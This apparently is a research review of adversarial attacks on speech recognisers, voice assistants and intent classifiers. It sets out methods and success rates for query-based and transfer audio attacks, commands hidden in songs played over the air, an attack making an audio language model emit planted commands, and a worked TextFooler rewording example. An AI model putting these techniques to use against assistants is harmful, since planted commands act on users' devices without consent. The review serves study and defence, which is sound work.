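In a listening test, 61 people transcribed a phone conversation with some altered passages. They got 98% of the unaltered passages right and 90% of the altered ones. Abdullah and colleagues report no significant difference because they had set a threshold of p < 0.01 in advance, and the result was p = 0.024. The difference would have been significant at the more usual threshold of 0.05. The altered speech remains understandable, but it is probably harder to understand than the original.

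### Learning from the transcripts

Deleting frequencies from the audio can't make the service transcribe a sentence the attacker has chosen. To do that, an attacker who can't see the model's parameters has to learn from the service's responses which changes to the audio bring the transcript closer to the target.

Confidence scores make this much easier, because the score for the target can rise before the transcript changes. If the service returns only text, most small changes to the sound bring back the same words and reveal nothing. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ALIF*, write the attacker's loss in this situation as

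loss = ‖d‖ if the transcript is exactly the target, and ∞ otherwise.

If a cloud service returns only text, an attacker who starts from an innocent recording can't tell which small changes bring it closer to the target command. Devil's Whisper, an earlier attack that hides commands in songs, used the service's confidence scores and needed about 1,500 queries. OCCAM, which used only the text, needed about 30,000.

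A cloud transcription service sometimes returns no text at all. In *PhantomSound*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023) mixed recordings of "stop" and "backward" and sent the result to Google's transcription service, which returned nothing. An image classifier still picks a label for a blend of a cat and a dog, so an attacker can blend two pictures and search for the point where the label changes. With speech, there may be a wide range of mixtures between two words for which the service returns nothing, and a search that starts in that range gets stuck there.

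PhantomSound cuts speech into snippets the length of a single speech sound, adds one to the victim's recording, and checks the transcript. If the transcript now has a smaller share of wrong letters compared with the target text, it keeps the snippet and adds another. In Guo and colleagues' example, the transcript changes from "stop" to "stopwhat", "stalk what", "back what" and finally "backward".

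By then the added sound may be loud, so the attack makes it quieter while checking that it still works. To find a direction, it adds faint random noises u₁, u₂, … to the recording, one per query, and computes

direction ≈ s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ + …,

where s is +1 if the noise broke the attack and −1 if the attack survived. The sum points roughly towards failure, so the attacker moves the other way. This is a crude substitute for the gradient. Earlier methods used each estimate for one small step, whereas PhantomSound keeps going in the same direction until the attack breaks, which saves most of the queries.

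Guo and colleagues tested the transcription services of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. An untargeted attack took about 300 queries and cost 5 to 12 cents. A targeted one took about 1,500 queries, cost 25 to 60 cents, and succeeded in 68% of cases. Google's service rejected unclear audio most often and took the most queries to attack, 345 for an untargeted attack, while Amazon's always returned a result and took 215. Rejecting unclear audio thus gives some protection, though not much at these prices.

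Some of the untargeted attacks that Guo and colleagues list as successful cause harmless errors, such as changing "right" to "write" or "yes" to "yeah". Most targeted examples change one word, such as "left" for "right", and the method can't rewrite long sentences. It also failed to turn "call mom" into an emergency call on two of the four services. When the researchers played their targeted clips to actual assistants, 11 to 16 of 25 attempts worked, depending on the device.

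PhantomSound couldn't attack Siri because Apple offers no public transcription service to query. For the other assistants, the attacker queries the company's paid transcription service and hopes the assistant uses a similar model.

ALIF avoids the silent gap by starting from the command, as the hidden voice commands do. A text-to-speech system turns the command into a list of numbers that represent its pronunciation, then turns those numbers into sound. Cheng and colleagues change the numbers and blur the resulting sound to make it as different from the original as possible while the service still transcribes the command correctly. The loss above is finite from the first query, so if a step goes too far, the attacker can keep the last version that worked.

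With its best settings, the ALIF attack produced 95.8% of the wanted transcripts for 12 phrases on services from Amazon, Microsoft, iFLYTEK and Tencent. Each sample took about 35 queries, which Cheng and colleagues compare with 1,500 for earlier attacks. But they made ten samples for each phrase and kept the best, so each phrase took closer to 350 queries, which is still far fewer than 1,500. A version that queries the service only once per sample worked for about a third of the phrases. Samples that still worked when played through a loudspeaker took about 400 queries each.

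After three months, all of the samples still worked on Amazon's service, over 90% on Microsoft's and Tencent's, and 74% on iFLYTEK's. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the samples being far from the model's decision boundary, the line at which its answer changes. An ordinary adversarial example sits just across that line, so a small update to the model can stop it from working.

Twenty volunteers who tried to transcribe ALIF commands had a word error rate of 80%, but the rate was only 55% for the five native English speakers. An English-speaking household might therefore understand a good part of a command that is meant to be hidden.

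### Building the attack on another model

An attacker can develop an attack on a surrogate model without querying the cloud service, so the provider sees no unusual traffic. Image attacks often transfer from one model to another, but Abdullah and colleagues noted in the Kenansville study that audio attacks had transferred with only limited success.

One reason is that a transcript contains many words, whereas an image classifier usually picks a single label. Suppose a perturbation has a 70% chance of making the hidden model produce each word the attacker wants, independently of the others. A seven-word command then comes out whole in 0.7⁷ ≈ 8% of attempts. If an untargeted perturbation has only a 30% chance of damaging each word, again independently, at least one of the seven words is wrong in 1 − 0.7⁷ ≈ 92% of attempts.

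Timing also makes it harder for an attack to transfer between models. Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026) point out in *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* that speech sounds vary in length, which makes it hard to steer audio towards an arbitrary phrase. Models also divide up time differently. DeepSpeech chooses a symbol for each frame while Whisper writes one token after another, so a perturbation that puts the right letter in the right frame for DeepSpeech may have little effect on Whisper's output. And a perturbation optimised number by number can exploit quirks that only the surrogate has. These explanations are plausible, but the studies here don't test them separately.

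Even within one company, an attack that works on one product can fail on another. Cheng and colleagues took ALIF samples that worked on Microsoft's and iFLYTEK's transcription services and tried them on the same companies' subtitling tools, where about half still worked.

Some published transfer rates are only estimates. The Kenansville study gives a 42% to 87% chance that a word altered to defeat Google's phone model will also defeat another recogniser, and only 3% to 31% for words altered to defeat DeepSpeech. Abdullah and colleagues calculated these figures without replaying the words, by counting how many had at least as much distortion as it took, on average, to defeat the second recogniser. The pattern makes sense, since audio distorted enough to defeat a strong model should often defeat a weak one.

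#### Changing features instead of samples

The strongest recent transfer result comes from the attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, which rebuilds speech from altered features instead of adding noise. WavLM, an open model, extracts the features, and a network called a vocoder turns them back into audio. With E for WavLM and V for the vocoder, the altered recording is

V(E(x) + d), where ‖d‖ is at most a fixed fraction of ‖E(x)‖.

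The attacker adjusts d to make the correct transcript as unlikely as possible on Whisper-small, while penalising jitter and extra high-frequency sound. This takes about ten seconds per recording on one graphics card. The attack targets features shared by many recognisers because changes to them may transfer to other models better than changes to individual audio samples.

Attacks do seem to work on models whose internals are hidden. One attack, which rebuilds the speech, was tested on models that the attacker hadn't used, and the word error rate was on average 26.6 percentage points higher than with the best previous attack. It reached 53% on the large Whisper model, 42% on wav2vec 2.0 and 40% on HuBERT, all open models. When the speech was rebuilt without the attack term in the loss, the rate was only 6.6%, so the rebuilding itself doesn't explain the errors. Ten volunteers transcribed the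 altered speech with a word error rate of 5.5%, so people could still understand it.

Most earlier attacks lose much of their effect against defended models, and here the difference is large. These are word error rates for English speech on Whisper-small:

| Defence | Best earlier attack | Feature-vocoder attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.5% | 75.4% |
| Training on attacked recordings (four versions) | 30% to 39% | 67% to 71% |
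| Low-pass filter | 42.0% | 68.4% |
| AudioPure, which cleans the audio with a generative model | 42.4% | 70.9% |
| WaveGuard, which transforms the audio | 55.4% | 57.0% |
| PVP Vote, another preprocessing defence | 79.5% | 78.6% |

The attack is weaker than its best rival on the undefended model and has almost no advantage in the last two rows of the table, but no defence in the table weakens it much. This is probably because the defences were designed for small additive noise, so a defender who trained on vocoder attacks might do better. The study tested only open models, and an attacker can't use the method to choose the transcribed words.

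#### One perturbation for every recording

In *DUAP*, Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested commercial services. They trained a single perturbation on 500 recordings, again with Whisper-small as the surrogate, and added it to 150 new ones. They also trained it to make speaker recognition, which checks whose voice is speaking, accept the recording as one chosen person. The speaker-recognition attack worked almost every time on six open models.

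An attack on speech recognition counted as successful if at least half the characters in the transcript were wrong. The success rate was 84.0% on Tencent's service, 84.2% on Alibaba's and 60.0% on iFLYTEK's, compared with 18.0%, 54.4% and 37.3% for an earlier attack without queries. Sun and colleagues trained the perturbation towards a specific sentence because this transferred better than pushing away from the correct one, but the service did not have to output that sentence for the attack to count as successful.

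Sun and colleagues' claim that the perturbation is imperceptible is hard to accept. Its signal-to-noise ratio is −7 decibels, so the added sound has about five times the energy of the speech. An automatic quality measure rated the resulting audio 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. In tests by Olivier and Raj, random noise with only as much energy as the speech gave Whisper-small a word error rate of 52%. None of the attacks that Sun and colleagues compare is plain noise, so some of the damage may come from loudness alone.

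### Searching through natural-sounding speech

Attacks that add noise to a recording usually have to make it sound worse to cause more transcription errors. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off with GATAS, which generates new speech. Like ALIF, it changes the pronunciation inside a text-to-speech system, but its aim is the opposite, a clip that sounds natural but is transcribed incorrectly.

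The system represents each speech sound in a sentence as a list of 512 numbers, h. GATAS mixes it with random numbers n of a similar size:

h′ = (1 − k)·h + k·n.

The weight k runs from 0, which leaves the sound alone, to 1, which replaces it with noise. Each speech sound has its own weight, so the search chooses perhaps a few dozen numbers instead of tens of thousands. An evolutionary algorithm tries many sets of weights, keeps those that make the transcript lose the most content words with the least change in sound quality, and varies them to produce the next generation. The algorithm needs only transcripts from the recogniser.

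Wilbrand Peña and colleagues report a 98% success rate on 100 sentences, but they count any change in the transcript as a success, even in runs that missed the stricter goal of losing half the content words at good sound quality. The attack targeted the smallest Whisper model and used about 5,067 queries per sentence on average, while a white-box attack in the same comparison needed 200 passes through the model. Queries to an open model are free, but their cost would add up on a commercial service. GATAS also can only produce its own speech, not alter what a user is saying.

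These clips may not be adversarial examples at all, because an adversarial example has to be one that a person would get right. The recogniser transcribed one GATAS clip of "A pound of sugar costs more than eggs" as "A town of Shubber costs more than eggs". If the changed pronunciation sounds like "town" to a person, the recogniser has transcribed it correctly, and the attack has only produced a different sentence.

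Ten listeners rated the clips almost as highly as unaltered synthetic speech, 4.81 against 4.92 out of 5 for sound quality and 3.86 against 4.01 for coherence. These ratings make it unlikely that most clips were gibberish, but they can't rule out mishearing, because someone who hears "night" instead of "light" may still find the sentence coherent. To rule it out, the listeners would have had to write down what they heard without seeing the original words. A clip should count only if people recover those words and the model doesn't. The feature-vocoder attack comes much closer to passing such a test. Until someone runs that test on GATAS, the 98% is best read as how often the transcript differed from the text the system was supposed to read out. That rate may be good enough for a developer who wants to find weak spots in a recogniser.

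### Any error, or a chosen command

A wrong transcript usually means that a request fails or the assistant asks again, but a planted command can make the assistant do something nobody asked for. In the table below, the high success rates for chosen commands come from attacks that start with a recording of the command and distort it until people can no longer understand it. These attacks work well on hidden models because the words are in the recording from the start. Devil's Whisper used confidence scores to hide commands in songs. In the comparison by Guo and colleagues, all ten of its commands worked on the services of Google, Microsoft and IBM, but only four worked on Amazon's. To turn someone's own speech into a different command, an attack has to change one transcript into another without a gradient. PhantomSound has the best result among these attacks, a 68% success rate, mostly for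 changes of a single word. For the two attacks in the table that need no queries, the researchers measured only wrong transcripts, not planted sentences. NI-OCCAM, an older attack without queries, planted commands on the Amazon Echo and Microsoft's Cortana with an average success rate of 50%, according to Cheng and colleagues.

The success column therefore mixes different achievements. All figures are for audio sent as files.

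| Attack | Access needed | Queries | Aim | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden commands (Abdullah and colleagues) | Transcripts | A few minutes of trials | Targeted, sounds like noise | At least one working version of every phrase, ten recognisers |
| Kenansville (Abdullah and colleagues) | Transcripts | At most 15 | Untargeted | At least 85% of single words wrong, five recognisers |
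| PhantomSound (Guo and colleagues) | Transcripts | About 200 on open models, about 300 on commercial services | Untargeted | 100% on the two open models |
| PhantomSound (Guo and colleagues) | Transcripts | About 1,500 | Targeted, changes the user's words | 68% |
| ALIF (Cheng and colleagues) | Transcripts | About 35 per sample, ten samples per phrase | Targeted, sounds garbled | Up to 95.8%, four services |
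| Feature-vocoder attack (*Beyond Waveform Robustness*) | Surrogate model | None | Untargeted | Word error rate of 40% to 53% on three other open models |
| DUAP (Sun and colleagues) | Surrogate model | None | Untargeted | Half the characters wrong in 60% to 84% of recordings, three services |
| GATAS (Wilbrand Peña and colleagues) | Transcripts | About 5,067 | Untargeted | Any change in 98% of transcripts, one small open model |

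## Do these attacks work outside the laboratory?

Most of the success rates so far are for audio sent as files. To reach another person's assistant, an attacker usually has to play the sound in a room, and a perturbation made of thousands of coordinated small changes often stops working when played aloud. Attackers can account for the room's effects in advance, though. Songs with hidden commands have set off assistants from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple, mostly from within half a metre and in quiet rooms.

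### What a room does to a perturbation

A small loudspeaker reproduces very low and very high frequencies poorly, so it weakens any part of the perturbation in those ranges. The microphone then filters the sound again. Voices, traffic and the loudspeaker's own electronics add noise. The attacker also can't control exactly when the recording starts, so the recogniser may slice the sound at different points than it did during optimisation.

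Echoes probably do the most damage. The microphone picks up the direct sound and then weaker copies from the walls, ceiling and furniture. The room impulse response, h, lists how strongly the sound arrives after each delay. The recorded sound at moment n is

h(0)·x(n) + h(1)·x(n−1) + h(2)·x(n−2) + …

This operation is a convolution, written x * h.

Suppose part of a perturbation is (1, −1, 1, −1), and the room adds one echo that arrives one step later at 0.8 times the strength. The microphone receives (1, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.8), so most of the pattern cancels out. A slower pattern, (1, 1, 1, 1), becomes (1, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 0.8), which is stronger. At 16,000 measurements a second, sound travels about two centimetres in one step, so moving the loudspeaker slightly can change which parts of the perturbation the room cancels.

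Smart speakers also use noise suppression, which is meant to remove sounds that aren't speech, and many perturbations resemble such sounds. It's hard to say how much this protects users, because noise suppression is included only in tests on real assistants, not in the simulations described below.

### Optimising for many rooms at once

An attacker who doesn't know the room can look for a perturbation that works in many. With H for a random choice of room and t for the target sentence, the standard method solves

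minimise E [ loss((x + d) * h, t) ] over rooms h drawn from H, while the peak of d stays below a limit.

E stands for the expected value, which the attacker estimates by averaging over R simulated rooms:

(1/R) · Σ (over rooms r = 1 to R) loss((x + d) * hᵣ, t).

A convolution uses only multiplication and addition, so the gradient can pass back through the simulated room to the recording. The idea comes from image recognition, where researchers used it to 3D-print a turtle that a classifier labeled a rifle from almost every angle. A change that helps in one room and hurts in the next adds little to the average across rooms, so the attacker has to rely on changes that help in most rooms, and these changes tend to be louder.

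Qin and colleagues tested attacks on the Lingvo speech recogniser, using 1,000 simulated rooms for training and 100 new ones for testing. Masked perturbations made without the training rooms worked every time as audio files but never in the simulated rooms. Optimising over the training rooms raised the success rate to between 63% and 65%, and adding masking lowered it to 50%. Even with masking, 83% of listeners heard noise in the clips, compared with 6% for clean audio. The simulated rooms also made ordinary speech harder to recognise, and Lingvo transcribed only 31% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake. The researchers never got these examples to work fully when physically played over the air.

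Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019), in *IMPERIO*, played their examples through a loudspeaker. They had white-box access to Kaldi and made the examples using simulated box-shaped rooms that varied in size, echo time and the positions of loudspeaker and microphone. For each setting, they played 20 examples five times each and counted those that Kaldi transcribed exactly as the attacker wanted. The best result was 5 of 20, in a laboratory with short echoes. With longer echoes it fell to 2 of 20. When they hid the perturbation below the hearing thresholds, at most 2 of 20 succeeded.

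The same method gave two working examples in a lecture room, one in a meeting room and one in an office. One worked with the loudspeaker outside the office and the door open. Schönherr and colleagues conclude that an attacker does better by simulating generic rooms than by fitting the simulation to the real room. The word error rates support this, but the generic and fitted simulations each produced the same number of fully successful examples, 6 out of 60 across speech, music and birdsong.

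In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) optimised a perturbation over more than 700 rooms and played it from a portable speaker to a laptop, leaving out one part of the simulation at a time. The word error rates are measured against the attacker's sentence, so a lower rate means a more successful attack.

| Simulation used | Exact transcripts | Word error rate |
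| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency filter, rooms and time shifts | 4 of 10 plays | 9% |
| No frequency filter | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| No time shifts | 1 of 10 | 24% |
| No rooms | 0 of 10 | 87% |

Each row comes from a single clip played ten times, so the difference between one success and two means little. The difference in the last row means more, because almost none of the target sentence survived without simulated rooms.

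Protopopov also found that masking made the attack work better, which is surprising because masking limits the perturbation. The masked version took 11.5 hours to compute, compared with one hour for the unmasked version, so the extra optimisation may explain the improvement. The masked clip still sounded noisy.

### Commands hidden in songs

Songs are a convenient place to hide commands because people play music near their devices and expect it to be loud. In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid 12 commands in 26 songs. All of them worked on Kaldi when sent as files, and the perturbation had between 1% and 4% of the song's energy.

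For the over-the-air test, the researchers added random noise during the optimisation instead of simulating rooms. They played two commands through three loudspeakers to an iPhone 1.5 metres away and sent its recordings to Kaldi. The attack succeeded 60% to 96% of the time, depending on the loudspeaker, but the perturbation now had about 70% of the song's energy. About 65% of listeners noticed something abnormal. Many blamed the loudspeaker, and nobody identified a word of the command.

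Yuan and colleagues define the success rate as the share of a command's words that Kaldi transcribes correctly, so a 90% rate is a weaker result than getting 90% of commands entirely right. If each word of a ten-word command independently had a 90% chance of being transcribed correctly, the whole command would come out right only about 35% of the time. This figure is only a rough guide, because real errors aren't independent.

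Kaldi isn't a commercial assistant either. On iFLYTEK's commercial voice keyboard, two short commands worked every time over the air and a third never did. "Open the door" also worked from a YouTube video at up to half a metre, and from a radio tuned to the researchers' own transmitter. But the keyboard only had to display the words, not act on them.

In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) moved on to real assistants. They trained a local model on the output of each company's transcription service and combined it with Kaldi to make the songs. In October 2019 they tested ten commands per target, playing each one 30 times, in two meeting rooms. The last column below adds up the successful plays they list for each command.

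| Target | Commands that worked as files | Commands that worked over the air | Successful plays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Assistant on a phone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 40% |
| Google Home Mini | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 69%, without the failed command |
| Microsoft Cortana | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 49% |
| Amazon Echo | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 59% |
| IBM's service, through a phone's microphone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 53% |

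The paper's headline success rate of 98% counts a command as successful if it worked at least twice in 30 plays. A single play worked roughly half the time. The Amazon row shows that file tests can also underestimate the danger. Amazon's transcription service sometimes failed to recognise even plain synthetic versions of the commands, while the Echo recognised them, perhaps because the two use different models or because the Echo accepts less certain matches.

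The songs played at 65 to 75 decibels, about as loud as conversation or music in a living room, against background noise of about 50 decibels. The loudspeaker was 5 to 50 centimetres from most devices and up to two metres from the Echo. The perturbation averaged 6% to 16% of the song's energy, depending on the target, much less than in CommanderSong's over-the-air test. Two thirds of the 70 listeners heard noise and 16% heard someone talking, but nobody recognised a command on first hearing.

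Seven of the songs also worked on Siri in January 2019 but had stopped working by July. Chen and colleagues then mixed ordinary spoken commands with music, and only one of the eight mixtures worked on Siri. They suspected that Apple had changed Siri to ignore speech with music behind it.

### Tests on newer devices

If Apple did make such a change, it didn't stop later attacks. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021), which introduced the NI-OCCAM attack, reported an average success rate of 52% on five assistants, including Siri. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) repeated NI-OCCAM with new songs on an iPhone 13 and a second-generation Echo Dot. The attack worked for four of ten commands on Siri and five on Alexa. KENKU, another earlier attack, worked for seven on Siri and nine on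 Alexa.

The paper's own attack, which optimises the song on four small open models, worked for all ten commands on both devices. The perturbation had less than 3% of the song's energy. However, a command counted as a success if any of its ten songs worked once in up to three plays. The loudspeaker stood about ten centimetres from the device in a quiet office. The Siri results suggest that an update can stop existing songs from working, but that an attacker can make new ones that work.

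A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no newer test of computed perturbations on an Echo, a Google Nest speaker or Siri. There may be one elsewhere, but it's unclear how well these songs would work on Alexa+, Gemini for the home or Siri AI.

Recent studies have tested other systems. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* describes an indoor test in which phones recorded speech from a loudspeaker. The word error rate was 7% for clean speech and 78% for speech rebuilt from altered features. The attack was untargeted and tested in one kind of setting, and the paper calls the test an initial validation.

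Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, attacked Qwen2-Audio, an open audio-language model. When sent as audio files, short noises made the model output sentences such as "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events" every time. To make the noises work when played through the air, the researchers optimised them under time shifts, added noise and missing patches of the spectrum, and they report that these attacks also worked. However, they had access to the model's parameters, and their setup had no separate wake-word detector or check before a payment.

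*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) is the most realistic recent test. It played commands while a user was talking to an assistant. Some were ultrasonic, and others were distorted, sped up or in another language, but none used computed perturbations. With the loudspeaker half a metre from the device, turning it from facing the device to 90 degrees away reduced the average success rate from 69% to 28%. Foreign-language commands remained more effective over distance. Three models followed them in 10 of 12 cases at two to five metres.

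Liu and colleagues also ran trials with 20 volunteers and a Doubao AI phone, a commercial device whose assistant can operate other apps. Volunteers often noticed the foreign-language or dialect commands but didn't understand them. In a separate demonstration, the phone sent its user's live location to the attacker, but that command was ultrasonic and exploited the microphone.

### Has anyone used such an attack?

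The best-known incident is still Burger King's 15-second advert, broadcast in April 2017, which used ordinary speech. An actor said Google's wake phrase and asked about the Whopper, and viewers' Google Home speakers answered. In *Watching Burger King's Newest Ad Puts Your Privacy in Jeopardy*, Price (2017) described this as hijacking the devices.

Google reacted the same day. According to Android Authority's *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates Google Home and Assistant* (2017), the speakers stopped responding to the advert but still answered people who asked the same question. Google had apparently registered the advert's sound clip, as it did for its own commercials. Blocking a known clip works for a broadcast, because every device picks up the same recording and the company can obtain a copy, but it wouldn't help against a song that an attacker plays once in one home.

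It is harder to establish whether criminals have used adversarial audio. The literature search for this section covered research papers and press reports on the Burger King advert, but not court records, police reports or company incident logs, so it can't rule out reported malicious cases. Even a complete search could miss attacks that nobody noticed.

If there really are no cases, the simplest explanation is that attackers have easier methods. When Chen and colleagues played plain synthetic speech to the four assistants, it worked in all 80 attempts, with no need for a surrogate model or hours of optimisation. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) notes that most studies test attacks only digitally, and that synthetic or replayed speech generally survives playback better than a perturbation. The survey covers systems that check who is speaking,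 but the same physics applies to voice assistants. Someone who can place a loudspeaker near an assistant can often wait until the room is empty and use an ordinary voice, since hiding the command only helps when somebody is there to hear it.

The other explanation is that victims don't recognise these attacks. The request history would show an ordinary command, and a person who finds the heating turned up is more likely to suspect a relative or a mistake than a song. Sadasivan and colleagues call the threat to bystanders "critically underestimated". They point out that a sound played in public can reach many people's devices, and that assistants are gaining the power to delete appointments or send money. A broadcaster also doesn't need a high success rate, because a song that works on one device in a hundred would still affect many people in a large audience.

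An attacker targeting one household has even more reason to use easier methods. Attacks are hard to notice, which makes the lack of reports weak evidence of safety but isn't evidence that attacks are happening. A hidden command that worked from across a room on the first play would change this assessment. Published tests on commercial assistants haven't shown that, since the loudspeaker was ten centimetres away in 2024 and at most two metres away in 2019. Foreign-language speech already works from across a room, but people there can hear it, and one of them may speak the language.

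## How can a change of wording mislead an intent classifier?

Even a perfect transcript can lead to the wrong action. An intent classifier learns from example requests which words go with which intent. If someone phrases a request in a way that is rare in those examples, the classifier may pick another intent, even though a person would understand the request at once. Programs can search for such wordings, and on written text they usually find one by changing less than a quarter of the words. Many of these changes exist only in writing, so far fewer of them can reach a voice assistant.

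### Why words are harder to perturb than sound

An attacker can change each of the 32,000 numbers in a recording by an amount too small to hear, and the effects of these changes add up. "Cancel the alarm" has only three words, and there is nothing halfway between "cancel" and another word. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, so an attacker with the model's parameters can compute a gradient with respect to those numbers. But a small step away from the numbers for "cancel" usually ends at a point that doesn't correspond to any word.

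Text attacks search through possible changes to whole words or letters. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software framework that reimplements 16 published attacks, splits each attack into four parts: a goal, such as producing any wrong label; constraints that the new text has to meet; a transformation that proposes changes; and a search method. The search method matters because the number of combinations grows rapidly with the length of the text. With 50 possible substitutes for each word, a six-word request has 51⁶, or about 17.6 billion, versions. Only one of the 16 attacks, DeepWordBug, has a version that aims at a chosen label.

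Changing a word can also change the correct intent. In an assistant that can both cancel and pause alarms, "cancel the alarm" and "pause the alarm" express different intents, even though they look like paraphrases, because the first deletes the alarm and the second keeps it for later. A classifier that switches intents when the wording changes this way is correct. This problem hardly arises with sound, because noise too faint to hear can't change what a speaker asked for.

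### TextFooler, step by step

The best-known attack of this kind is TextFooler. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) tested it on BERT, a language model that developers often adapt for classification. The attacker needs to see the model's predicted label and confidence scores, but not its parameters.

In this hypothetical example, a classifier receives the request "cancel the alarm for tomorrow morning" and gives the intent "cancel alarm" a confidence of 0.91 and "set alarm" 0.05.

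TextFooler first removes one word at a time and measures how much the classifier relied on it. As long as the label stays the same, the importance of a word w is

importance(w) = confidence in the right label with w − confidence in the right label without w.

If removing the word flips the label, TextFooler adds the amount by which the confidence in the new label rose.

| Word removed | Confidence in "cancel alarm" | Importance |
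| --- | --- | --- |
| cancel | 0.22 ("set alarm" rises to 0.64) | (0.91 − 0.22) + (0.64 − 0.05) = 1.28 |
| alarm | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| morning | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| tomorrow | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| the, for | 0.90 each | 0.01 each |

The attack skips "the" and "for", since replacing such words tends to ruin the grammar, and tries to replace "cancel" first. It looks up to 50 of the nearest words in a table of word vectors built so that synonyms point in similar directions. A grammar filter keeps only words that are the same part of speech. A separate model then measures how similar the whole new sentence is to the original, and the attack discards any sentence that scores below a threshold, here 0.80. It sends only the remaining sentences to the classifier.

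| Substitute for "cancel" | Filters | Confidence in "cancel alarm" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cancellation | rejected, a noun | – |
| pause | rejected, similarity 0.76 | – |
| annul | passes | 0.66 |
| scrap | passes | 0.48 |

Neither remaining substitute flips the label, so TextFooler keeps "scrap", which lowers the confidence most, and moves on to the word "alarm". With "scrap the buzzer for tomorrow morning", the confidence in "cancel alarm" falls to 0.37 and "set alarm" leads with 0.46, so the search stops after ten queries. If several substitutes had flipped the label, TextFooler would have picked the one closest in meaning to the original. Most people given this request would still delete the alarm, though a strict judge might object to "buzzer".

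If the similarity model had scored "pause" slightly higher, the search would probably have ended there. The label would have changed to "pause alarm", and TextFooler would have recorded a successful attack even though the classifier had labeled the changed request correctly.

### How often it works

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each of seven collections, which included reviews, news articles and pairs of sentences. For the pairs, the model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. None of the collections contained requests to an assistant. These are some of the results for BERT:

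| Task | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short film reviews | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Long film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| News topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Sentence pairs | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

The sentence pairs are closest to a voice request in length, and changing one or two words in them was usually enough to cause an error. Much of the attack's success depends on the ranking step, which determines which words to change. When the researchers changed the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT still got 59% of the sentence pairs right.

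Two native speakers then labelled a mix of 100 original and 100 altered texts for each of two tasks. The labels for the altered text matched those for the original in 92% of film reviews but only 85% of sentence pairs. So some of the apparent errors on sentence pairs are probably like "pause the alarm". Jin and colleagues give the example that "a kid with red hat is running" implies that a kid is running, but not that a girl is running. Their similarity measure is also less stable for texts of up to about ten words. Most requests to an assistant are shorter than that, so the meaning filter would be weakest on requests about alarms and lights.

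A smart speaker doesn't reveal confidence scores either. An attacker could run TextFooler on a surrogate model, but the altered text transferred only moderately well to other models, which still got 49% to 68% of the sentence pairs and 75% to 90% of the long film reviews right. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) adapts TextFooler to large language models by asking the model how confident it is and using the stated number to rank the words. This could work with a chatbot, but a speaker that only switches off the alarm gives the attacker very little information for ranking words.

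### Which changes can be spoken

Many published text attacks can't reach an assistant by voice, but a rewording such as "Scrap the buzzer" can. *From Hero to Zéroe* (Eger and Benz, 2020) catalogues ten ways to alter the letters of a text while keeping it mostly readable to people. The first five rows below are based on that catalogue, with examples for an alarm request. The other rows show changes a speaker can make or a recogniser can introduce.

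| Change | Example | Does it reach the classifier by voice? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look-alike letters | "cancel the älarm" | No |
| Inserted symbols | "cancel the al.ar.m" | No |
| Missing vowels | "cncl the alrm" | No |
| Keyboard slips | "cancel the alarn" | No |
| Respelling by sound | "kancel the allarm" | No, speech recognition writes the usual spelling |
| Paraphrase | "I won't need the alarm after all" | Yes |
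| Word order | "the alarm for tomorrow, cancel it" | Yes |
| Hesitation or self-correction | "cancel the seven, sorry, the eight o'clock alarm" | Yes, though some recognisers drop the "um" |
| Sound-alike words | "for three people" becomes "free people" | Yes, speech recognition itself makes the change |

Speech recognition removes most misspellings, though not by design, because it mostly writes dictionary words. DeepSpeech can still produce non-words because it spells letter by letter, and PhantomSound got "stopwhat" out of another recogniser. But a speaker can't ask for an accent on an "a" or a full stop in the middle of a word, so these changes can reach the classifier only if someone types the request or the assistant imports text from a message or a calendar.

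The filter happens to remove the most damaging changes. Eger and Benz tested their catalogue on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, by altering 20%, 50% or 80% of the words. Putting look-alike letters in 20% of the words lowered the model's score on sentence pairs by more than 40%. Respelling words by sound, the weakest attack, lowered its score by at most 10% on any of the three tasks, even with 80% of the words altered.

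Changes that can be spoken also don't need an attacker. People paraphrase, hesitate and correct themselves all day, and recognisers mishear them.

### What hesitation and mishearing did to older classifiers

Liu, Takanobu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog*, built a toolkit called LAUG to imitate such changes. It starts from written conversations with known intents and slots, and alters the user's side in four ways:

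- **Word changes** insert, delete, swap or replace single words, or put in an unfamiliar name, such as "Liverpool" for "Cambridge". In that case the correct slot changes too.
- **Paraphrases** come from a language model that receives the intent and slots and writes a new sentence. (Facebook researchers made theirs by translating requests into another language and back.)
- **Misheard words** come from a round trip. Google's speech synthesis reads the sentence aloud, and DeepSpeech 2 transcribes it. "Leicester" can come back as "lester".
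- **Hesitations** include "um", repeated words, false starts, and self-corrections such as "I want to go to Liverpool, sorry I mean Cambridge".

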